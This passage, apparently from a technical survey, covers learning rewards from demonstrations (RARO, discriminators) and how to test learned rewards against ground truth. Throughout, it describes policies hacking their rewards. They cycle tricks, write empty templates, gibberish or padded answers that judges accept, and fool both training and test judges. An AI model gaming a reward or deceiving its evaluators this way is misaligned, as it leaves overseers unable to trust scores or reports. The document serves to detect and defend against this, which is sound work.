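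SFT is a weak baseline on DeepMath because Cai and colleagues discarded the dataset's worked solutions, so SFT trained the models to state an answer without reasoning. A stronger baseline is reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for making the reference answer probable, similar to the method of Tang and colleagues. It reached 49.3% on DeepMath with the 7B model, 8.2 points below RARO, but only 2.2% on Countdown.

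RARO's advantage over SFT on Countdown depends on how many tokens the model can use to reason. SFT scored 40.7% at every budget. RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens and 54.4% with 2,048, and the model trained with 2,048 scored 61.3% when allowed 4,096.

RARO also takes more computation than RLVR. Each training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. On Countdown, RARO also needed more steps to reach similar accuracy, because the critic must learn to judge answers before its feedback can help the policy.

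### Poetry

The third task, writing poetry, has no verifier. Cai and colleagues collected about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, had GPT-5 write a prompt for each and treated the original poem as the expert's answer. GPT-5 also compared the models' poems with the originals on 256 held-out prompts, where a 50% win rate would mean parity. At 7B, RARO's poems won 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for SFT and 1.2% for the untrained model.

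This is a large improvement when GPT-5 is the judge, but the paper reports no human judgements of the poems. Training was also less stable than on mathematics. The policy's and critic's rewards oscillated, and so did the validation score, though it rose overall. Cai and colleagues leave open how far the oscillations reflect real ambiguity about what makes a good poem. In one published example, the critic's reasoning is partly incoherent, with phrases such as "abstractus timeframe-filled poem".

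### What the critic learns

During training, the critic is always given the expert's answer. To use the critic without an expert answer, Cai and colleagues ran a knockout tournament among the policy's own answers. The critic judged each pair four times, and the answer it preferred more often advanced.

With 16 answers per question, the tournament raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. The same procedure raised the untrained model from 44.2% to 50.8%, so some of this ability was there before training. On Countdown, RARO with a tournament reached 75.0%, compared with 71.0% for the RLVR model. The critic can therefore often identify a correct answer without an expert answer to compare it with. But the paper doesn't compare the tournament with majority voting, which often beat the learned reward in Fanconi and colleagues' experiments.

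The tournament helped much less with poetry. The 7B model's win rate stayed at 25.0%, and its average score from GPT-5 rose only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. Training against the critic had improved the policy's poems by GPT-5's standard, but the critic could barely pick out the best of them. Perhaps the 16 poems were too similar, or the critic's criteria differed from GPT-5's.

The frequency of ties suggests that the critic judges mathematics fairly leniently. After about 150 steps, around 70% of its judgments were ties. If this figure comes from the 1.5B model on DeepMath, which Cai and colleagues used for their ablations, it is well above that model's test accuracy of 41%. Suppose accuracy was similar during training and every correct answer got a tie. Then about half of the wrong answers must also have got one, since $(0.70-0.41)/0.59\approx0.49$. Each would have received the same 0.6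 reward as a correct answer. Such errors could account for much of the gap between RARO and RLVR.

### Which components matter

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 | Accuracy and answer length grew steadily |
| Separate networks for policy and critic | 39.4 | No specific failure reported |
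| No tie option | 38.6 | No specific failure reported |
| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9 | The policy's reward became much noisier |
| Critic doesn't reason before judging | 35.9 | The critic always declared a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 | The critic's reward oscillated, then the critic always declared a tie |

Each result has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the first two drops could be due to chance. The other three are larger, at 4.4 to 5.9 points, and two of them bring the model down to about the level of SFT (35.7%).

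The replay buffer addresses a form of reward hacking in which the policy cycles through tricks. Without the buffer, the policy found a trick that earned undeserved reward, the critic learned to detect it, and the policy switched to another. By the time the policy returned to the first trick, the critic could no longer detect it. After about 300 steps, this cycle made the critic's reward swing severely, and eventually the reward gave the policy no useful signal. The buffer puts old answers in half of the critic's pairs, so the critic keeps training on every trick the policy has used.

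### Where ground truth still enters

RARO's rewards don't call a verifier, but its experiments on mathematics use ground truth in several other ways. The most important is the expert's answer, which on DeepMath is the same reference answer that the RLVR verifier uses. Unlike the verifier, the critic isn't told which answer is the reference, but it can detect that two answers agree without solving the problem, which makes correct answers easy to reward. This doesn't work for poems or legal opinions, because two good answers almost never match.

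Cai and colleagues also filtered the expert data for Countdown, discarding every puzzle that GPT-5 couldn't solve. This required knowing whether its answers were correct. To filter legal opinions the same way, a developer would have to ask experts to check them.

Cai and colleagues probably also used ground truth to choose the final models. For each method, they kept the checkpoint with the highest validation performance. They don't say which signal they used, but they report DeepMath's validation results as accuracy, which suggests that they compared answers with the key. For poetry, the validation values look like GPT-5's scores. They also compared training settings on validation data. Changing the tie rewards made little difference on DeepMath, where accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0%. The choice of checkpoint could matter more on poetry, where the validation score oscillated.

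A developer with no verifier would need another way to decide when to stop training. The critic's own reward is a poor guide, because it measures performance against a policy that is changing at the same time.

### Why a critic worked where a discriminator did not

In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, training on a discriminator alone did not improve accuracy. No experiment isolates why this result differs from RARO's, so the explanations here are inferences.

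The discriminator scored each program through a classification layer, without an expert's fix for comparison and without written reasoning. RARO's critic has both, and the ablations suggest that both help. But with either one removed, the 1.5B model still ended about 6 or 7 points above its starting accuracy, so neither is likely to be the whole explanation. SFT achieved a similar result, though, so some of this gain may not require a good critic.

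The tasks also differ in how much style an answer contains. A DeepMath answer can be as short as "$y=x$", which leaves a critic little to judge except whether it is correct. A program contains many other clues about who wrote it, including the size of the edit. If this is the main reason, RARO's success on mathematics is weaker evidence about legal opinions, where style gives even more clues.

### Freezing the reward or retraining it

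A developer can fit the reward once and freeze it, or keep retraining it on the policy's new answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compares the two directly. The policy soon exploited the frozen discriminator by writing very long replies, as PARED's policy did with frozen classifiers. The frozen discriminator was still a fair attempt at a good reward, because it started out matched to the policy. The researchers first trained the policy on GPT-5-Chat's replies with SFT, then trained the discriminator on that policy's outputs for two epochs.

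Retraining the reward corrects an exploited fault only after the policy has started to use it, and only if the fault is rarer in the expert's answers than in the policy's. Training against a retrained reward can also lose its advantage over SFT if the discriminator has no separate warm-up. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a 7B model trained without one scored 49.0 in GPT-4o's evaluation, compared with 49.2 for SFT and 50.8 for the full method. The researchers also picked each final model by its GPT-4o score from among checkpoints whose replies had an acceptable length, which could hide some drift towards long replies.

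Retraining means that the reward keeps changing, and a replay buffer makes the changes smaller. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of answer. The expert gives the first kind 80% of the time, while the current policy gives it 20% of the time. A discriminator trained only on current answers would ideally score the first kind higher by

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\log 16\approx2.77.$$

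Suppose recent versions of the policy gave the two kinds equally often, and half of the discriminator's negative examples come from them. The first kind then makes up 35% of the negatives, and the gap falls to

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.65}\approx2.01.$$

The order is the same. The reward reacts less to temporary changes in the policy, but it is slightly out of date. Ma and colleagues show that the buffer makes the reward more accurate when it reduces variance by more than the squared bias it adds.

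The choice also affects which prompts a developer can use. RARO compares every policy answer with an expert's answer to the same question, so each training prompt needs a demonstration. A frozen reward that scores one answer at a time can be used on any prompt, and experts can test it before training begins. When most prompts have no demonstration, a practical compromise is to train the policy briefly against a frozen reward, then refit the reward on the policy's new answers to the prompts that have demonstrations.

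### Over-optimisation

The frozen discriminator failed because of *over-optimisation*, in which a policy's learned reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They fitted smaller reward models to its preference labels, trained policies to maximise the smaller models' rewards, and used the large model's scores as the measure of true quality.

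Quality at first rose, then fell, as the policy moved away from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in quality under reinforcement learning approximately followed

$$d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The formula returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far. By this formula, all the improvement is gone when the KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

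Larger reward models and more data gave better results. A KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping earlier, and did not give higher quality at the same KL distance. These reward models learned from preferences, so the constants don't apply to rewards learned from demonstrations.

Testing a reward on held-out data doesn't rule out this problem. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a small enough average error guarantees a good policy, but how small depends on the data. For any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions under which a policy trained on the learned reward can still do very badly. This is because the error is averaged over answers from the old distribution, while training moves the policy towards answers that the reward overrates, even if they were rare in that distribution.

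Suppose, for example, that ordinary answers deserve a reward of 0.5 and the learned reward gives them that. One answer in 1,000 is an empty template in the expert's layout, which deserves 0 but gets 1. The average error is then only 0.001, but the policy that maximizes the learned reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of writing a template by $e^{0.5/\beta}$.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Share of templates in the best policy's answers | Average true quality |
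|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 13% | 0.44 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 96% | 0.02 |

Halving $\beta$ turns a moderate loss into an almost complete one. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures can still occur with the kinds of penalty developers commonly use. A penalty strong enough to prevent every such failure might also prevent most of the improvement.

A recent case comes from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores a student model's answers and the student learns from those scores. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two pairs of models on competition mathematics. In one pair, the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points and its behaviour came to match the teacher's. In the other, training concentrated the student's probability on a narrow set of pathological behaviours.

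To see why, the researchers took a fixed set of answers from before training and measured how the student's probability of each one changed. The student that collapsed had overfitted to answers that showed the pathological behaviour but that the teacher scored highly. It had learned the reward well, including its mistakenly high scores for those answers. This teacher's scores didn't come from a reward fitted to demonstrations, so the case shows only that a capable model's scores can fail in this way too.

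### How much error training can tolerate

However, there is evidence that training often works with quite inaccurate rewards. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question has a rubric of weighted criteria, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. They screened 52 judges and used 12 for training. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained policies.

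The table shows some of the results for the 8B model on hard medical questions. Agreement is the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of the training judge's verdicts, measured against those of the three stronger models.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
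| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Gemma 4 26B did as well as its larger relative despite lower agreement. Across all three fields, it achieved 95% of the improvement from the best judge in each comparison. Its verdicts cost about $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Plesner and colleagues picked this judge after seeing the results, and they did not run controlled repeats to measure chance differences.

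In the same table, Qwen3 8B matched Gemma 4 26B's agreement but left the policy worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues could not establish why. With LFM2 24B as judge, the smallest policy's average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. The amount of error therefore doesn't determine the result, and the kind of error may matter more.

Random errors do the least harm. Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier study of coding tasks in which randomly flipping up to 20% of test results lowered performance by only about 1 point. Under Gupta and Joshi's formula, if 20% of passes and 20% of failures are flipped, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so the average update still favours correct answers.

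Errors tied to a feature of the answer behave differently. Suppose a judge is always right, except that it passes every answer containing a certain phrase. If 1% of the starting policy's answers contain the phrase, the judge's error rate is at most 1%, far below 20%. But a policy that learns to add the phrase gets the full reward whether or not its answers are correct.

The experiments with real judges partly cover this second kind of error. A judge's mistakes depend on the text, and the policies could have learned to exploit them, especially since training had no effective KL penalty. Most of the policies still improved. But Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, and they measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, not on the answers the policies later wrote. The three models that scored the policies may also share biases with the training judges, in which case exploiting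 a shared bias would look like improvement.

Answers to the legal and financial questions did grow longer in a way that resembles hacking. With every training judge, their average length rose from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. The extra text may have been useful, and Plesner and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether it was. They also cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which policies did learn to exploit their judges' biases.

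A rubric gives the judge narrow questions about each answer, such as whether it mentions a particular risk, which limits what a policy can gain from a mistaken verdict. Flipping one verdict on a hard medical question changed the policy's overall test score by only 0.00085 on average. A reward fitted to demonstrations usually gives one number for the whole answer, so a single overweighted feature can raise the entire score.

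## Testing the learned reward against ground truth

Because a policy moves away from the answers used to fit its reward, a test of that reward needs ground-truth labels for what the policy writes now. Without a verifier, these labels have to come from experts, and there will be few of them. Suppose the experts can judge 600 answers. A developer could spend them as follows:

1. Label 200 answers from the starting policy and measure how well the reward separates good from bad.
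2. Edit some of these answers to look for shortcuts, and spend 50 labels on checking that the edits changed only what they should.
3. Freeze the reward, train a fresh policy on it, and label 50 high-scoring answers at each of three checkpoints.
4. Keep the last 200 labels for the final policy, on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The labels reserved in step 4 are needed because labels already used to choose a checkpoint or a pass mark no longer give an unbiased test of that choice.

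### Labelling what the policy writes

Say that the reward accepts an answer if its score is above a chosen mark. Suppose that 20% of the policy's answers are correct, and that the reward accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, it accepts 180 correct and 80 wrong, so the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{180}{180+80}=69\%.$$

Now suppose that training raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 60% and changes nothing else. The reward then accepts 180 correct and 480 wrong answers, so the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 27%. The overall acceptance rate rises from 26% to 66%. A developer who watched only the learned reward would see a large improvement, even though the policy had become no more accurate.

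Shifts of this size do occur. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. That comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning, but a policy also changes during training, so the developer has to repeat the test.

With $n$ labels and a true share of $p$, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a share of 70%, this is 6 points either way for 200 labels and 13 points for 50. Fifty labels are therefore enough to detect a fall from 69% to 27%, but not one from 69% to 60%.

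These margins assume that the developer labels only accepted answers. A random sample of 200 answers would contain only about 52 accepted ones, which brings the margin back to 13 points. Since scoring takes little compute, the developer can have the policy write about 770 answers and label only the 200 or so that the reward accepts. But those labels give no information about correct answers that the reward rejects. In the example, only 20 of the 740 rejected answers are correct, so labeling 100 rejected answers would find about three of them. A sample of that size is large enough to reveal that a large share of the rejected answers are correct, if that is the case, but too small to estimate the rate.

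Another measure takes prompts with at least one correct and one wrong answer, and counts how often the correct answer scores higher. Random scoring would give 50%. This measure needs no pass mark, so the undetermined shift between prompts doesn't affect it. It is also closer to the comparison that GRPO makes.

Huang and colleagues show that a learned checker can improve on a fixed test set and still fail when a policy is trained against it. They fine-tuned a small language model to judge mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed test set, this raised the model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then trained a policy using the rule-based checker and the fine-tuned model together, and at each checkpoint GPT-4o judged new answers to 1,000 training questions. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o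 judged fewer answers correct. The policy had learned to write a single symbol such as "{", or long strings of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted. The original model was less accurate on the fixed test set but did not have this problem in training.

Errors don't always spread this way, so the developer can't assume that they will or that they won't. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied policies trained on unit tests that accept some wrong programs, and found that the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat throughout training.

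Labeling the newly accepted answers is the most sensitive way to detect a change. In the example, the 400 additional acceptances are all wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for grading criteria on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and a panel of other judges as the reference. Early in training, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied. By the end, the rate was about 25 points higher.

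### Editing answers to find shortcuts

Labels show how often the reward is wrong but not why. To find out, the developer can vary one property of an answer at a time and see how the score changes.

| Edit to a correct pump solution | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Remove the "Answer:" line or change the layout | Stay about the same |
| Add a correct but unnecessary explanation of litres per minute | Stay about the same |
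| Change "3 hours" to "2 hours" and leave the rest alone | Fall |
| Replace the whole solution with "Let me solve this step by step" | Fall a long way |

The relative size of these changes matters. In the earlier example, removing the "Answer:" line from a correct solution lowered its score by 4.39, while making the solution wrong lowered it by only 2.09.

This test needs few labelled answers, because each one can be edited in many ways. Inserting an error makes an answer worse by construction, so no expert has to judge the result. Fanconi and colleagues ran a version of this test for per-step rewards when they checked whether token scores drop at an altered number.

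Even strong reward models do badly on such edits. *reWordBench* (2025) changes the inputs of reward models in ways that preserve their meaning or the ranking of the answers, and the accuracy of some leading models fell well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult subset. Changes to the prompt can matter as well as changes to the answer, and *Reward Auditor* (2025) includes edits that only add quotation marks or extra spaces to the user's request. Gupta and Joshi also cite a policy trained on a process reward model that lost 43% of its gain in reward when its answers were rephrased.

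Some edits change more than the developer intends. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the templates in reWordBench guarantee the same meaning, but more natural edits, such as converting text to speech and back, may not. A language model's paraphrase can also add the model's own style. The 50 labels in step 2 are meant to catch such cases.

Results from edits don't reliably predict results from training. Huang and colleagues tried 13 types of nonsense answer on a range of judging models. One model accepted many of them, but their policy never exploited it. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe the opposite case, a process reward model that resisted deliberate attacks but that a policy still learned to exploit. Reinforcement learning can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test with an edit.

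### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

The next test uses training as the search method. The developer freezes the reward and trains a new policy on it, starting from the reference model with a different random seed. Experts then label the new policy's answers.

Training a policy on the learned reward is a stricter test than using the reward to pick the best of several answers, as in the R-AIRL and RARO experiments. Picking the best of 16 can make any answer at most 16 times as probable. If the policy writes a high-scoring but empty answer once in a million attempts, selection will return it at most 16 times in a million. Training has no such limit and can make that answer the policy's usual output.

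It is also stricter than judging the policy that trained alongside the reward. That policy learned from a succession of rewards, each adjusted to the policy's latest outputs, and the final reward may be sensible only for behavior close to the final policy's. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) reports a clear case in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives average returns under the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

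| Reward used for training | Policy trained alongside the reward | Fresh policy | Fresh policy with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from preferences | | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL policies matched the policy trained on the true reward, but training a new policy on either AIRL reward failed. The state-only result conflicts with that of Fu and colleagues, who found that new policies trained on their state-only reward consistently reached the goal after the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues do not explain the difference, though they describe AIRL's training as slow and unstable.

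McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied how such failures arise with rewards learned from preferences. On a simulated running task, they trained the original policy for 1 to 8 million steps while learning the reward. Longer training improved the original policy but led to worse results when new policies were trained on the final reward. They attribute this to a good policy producing mostly good behaviour, which leaves few examples of the path from bad to good for training the reward. Demonstrations have the same weakness, since nearly all of them are good. In a smaller environment, averaging five reward networks removed the failures, because the networks rarely all gave the same mistakenly high score.

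Some rewards pass the test. McKinney and colleagues cite an IRL method by Ni and colleagues that produced rewards on which new policies reached the expert's level. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards were near-optimal in three environments. In one of these, a glucose monitoring simulation, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. Passing the test therefore shows only that a reward works for about as much training as the test used.

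A fresh policy can also fail the test even when the learned reward is good, because reinforcement learning sometimes fails to optimise it. If the policy still scores low on the learned reward, the training failed. If it scores high but its answers are bad, the reward is wrong. A policy can also pass even when the reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. A policy trained on this reward correctly chooses A, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the user's last choice.

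### Comparing reward functions with EPIC and STARC

The method of Gleave and colleagues would detect that error without training a policy, because it compares whole reward functions. It is called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), and its first step removes potential shaping from each reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

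The capital letters inside the average are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the tester chooses. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward, it also subtracts $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from the first term of the average, so the two cancel. The second term cancels $-\Phi(s)$ in the same way, and the third removes any constant. The next step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

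$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A distance of 0 means the rewards differ on these transitions only by shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 means they are exact opposites.

The choice of inputs can determine the result. For complete answers to a single question, shaping only adds a constant, so the comparison reduces to the correlation between the two rewards. The reward fitted earlier to the pump question gave $-0.92$ to "180 minutes", $0.85$ to "3 hours" and $-0.69$ to "2 hours", while a verifier that handles units gives 1, 1 and 0.

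| Answers included, with equal weight | Distance from the verifier |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.55 |
| "3 hours" and "2 hours" | 0 |
| "180 minutes" and "2 hours" | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose this dependence. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot in the maze, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured over an expert's movements and 0.397 when measured over a mixture of expert and random movements. The larger distance correctly indicated that Mirage was a poor reward to train on, since policies trained on it did as badly as those trained on the AIRL rewards.

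They also prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an optimal policy can lose. However, the limit grows in proportion to a factor $K$, which measures how much more often such a policy makes some transition than the coverage distribution does. If a policy writes a certain text 1,000 times as often as that text appears in the test set, $K$ is at least 1,000 and the guarantee is useless in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC combines states at random, which takes learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. For text, the combinations would include pairs of passages in which neither can follow the other.

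Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, instead use the environment's actual transition probabilities. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics cancel shaping and scale, and also any movement of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves its average unchanged. One way to do this replaces the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

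where $V^\pi$ is the value of each state under any fixed policy $\pi$, and $S'$ is the random next state. A STARC metric then divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

The reward for winning and the reward for losing have a STARC distance of 0 for the lawyer who wins half her cases. This is correct while the odds are even, because both rewards rank her options identically. If a change in the law shifts the odds, the distance must be recalculated. EPIC's calculation doesn't include the odds, so it generally gives the two rewards a nonzero distance even when the odds are even.

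A small STARC distance between two rewards guarantees a small worst-case loss from optimising one when the other is the true reward, and a large distance guarantees a large worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues show that the EPIC distance guarantees neither under their definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies, not just optimal ones.

Both methods need a second reward to compare with, and the true reward is unavailable outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned from different data or with different methods, because those that agree are more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence, though, because the rewards could have learned the same shortcut. Disagreement is more useful to a developer with few labels, who can send experts the answers that two learned rewards rank differently.

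### Looking inside the reward

Inspecting the reward network might reveal a fault before any policy exploits it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) mapped which parts of an image affected a learned reward's score. The maps suggested that the reward relied on accidental cues, even though it matched the true reward in its training environment. Tests in a modified environment confirmed that its scores were wrong there.

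Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply a more elaborate method to language models that developers have already trained on human preferences. It has three stages:

1. **Recover a reward.** For each prompt, a network sees one response from the trained model and four from the model before that training, and learns to give the trained model's response the highest score.
2. **Split the score into features.** A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites internal activations as a combination of a few active features, turns each score into a sum of contributions from these features.
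3. **Find the suspicious features.** Beigi and colleagues compare each feature's average contribution on known examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution. They flag features that raise the score on these examples and are more than two standard deviations above normal.

They tested the first stage on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and original scores was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the introduction claims at least 0.89 throughout. New policies trained on the recovered rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the original trained models, where 50% would be parity. This is a good result on the frozen-reward test, but the "ground truth" was itself a learned reward model. The result therefore shows that IRL can recover what a model was trained to do, which may differ from what people wanted.

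The probability that a random hacked response got a higher hacking score than a random normal one was between 0.86 and 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as counting words. The abstract's claim of more than 90% precision does not appear in the detailed results. For a model that had learned to write at length, the flagged features included restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. In a model that had become too cautious, penalising the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

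A developer who has fitted a reward to demonstrations already has the network, so they can skip the first stage. The third stage is harder because it needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so it can find only faults that someone has already noticed. Frozen-reward training can supply some of these examples. The developer can then use edits to test whether a flagged feature changes the score.

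### Warning signs during training

The main warning sign is a learned reward that keeps rising while the share of labelled answers that are correct does not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this over-optimisation. Labels are available at only a few checkpoints, so it helps to watch for signs that don't require labels in between.

| What changes | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The learned reward jumps suddenly | The policy has found a trick | Read the highest-scoring answers |
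| Answers approach the length limit or become very short | The reward favours length or accepts empty answers | Compare scores at similar lengths |
| Many answers start to look alike | One phrase or template earns a high score | Remove the phrase and score the answers again |
| The policy scores higher than the demonstrations | Real improvement, or a feature that the reward overrates | Have experts compare the two without knowing the source |

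None of these signs proves that the reward is at fault, since harder questions may need longer answers and a policy can improve quickly. Training may also be going wrong when none of them appears. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained on rewards from their own outputs lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, yet their average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Tracking some of the same prompts across checkpoints can help catch such losses.

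### When the judge is another model

If experts can judge only a few answers, another language model can judge the rest, but its verdicts need correcting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates on answers that people have also labelled, and reporting a confidence interval. If the judge passes a share $a$ of answers, Gupta and Joshi's error formula gives the true accuracy as

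$$\theta=\frac{a-\rho^+}{J},$$

where $\rho^+$ is the judge's false positive rate and $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, as before. For a judge with the error rates of the first example, $a=0.26$, $\rho^+=0.1$ and $J=0.8$, so $\theta=0.2$, the right answer.

After training, the judge passes 66% of answers. With the old error rates, the formula gives $(0.66-0.1)/0.8=0.70$, although the policy's accuracy is still 20%. With the new rates, it gives $(0.66-0.6)/0.3=0.20$. The correction therefore needs new human labels whenever the policy changes much. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one set of error rates for different models without justification, and notes that the correction is unstable when $J$ is low. For example, if the human labels put $\rho^+$ at 0.57 instead of 0.60, the estimate after training rises from 20% to 27%. The same 3-point error before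 training would have raised it only to 23%.

Adding more judges helps less than you might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent judges. They also describe policies that learned to fool both the judge they trained on and the stronger judge meant to test them. A test judge should therefore come from a different model family than the reward, and should not be used for training or choosing checkpoints.

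A more accurate judge can't make up for grading on the wrong criteria. In the medical experiments with rubrics, using a stronger judge in training stopped wrongly credited criteria from increasing, but judges who did not see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

If no expert can tell whether an answer is good, the developer can still test the reward by inserting known errors into answers, using similar questions with known answers, or waiting for an outcome, such as a court's decision on a legal argument. A reward that fails these checks is unsuitable for training, but even one that passes may be wrong on the questions nobody can judge, and a model's approval is not enough to rule that out.
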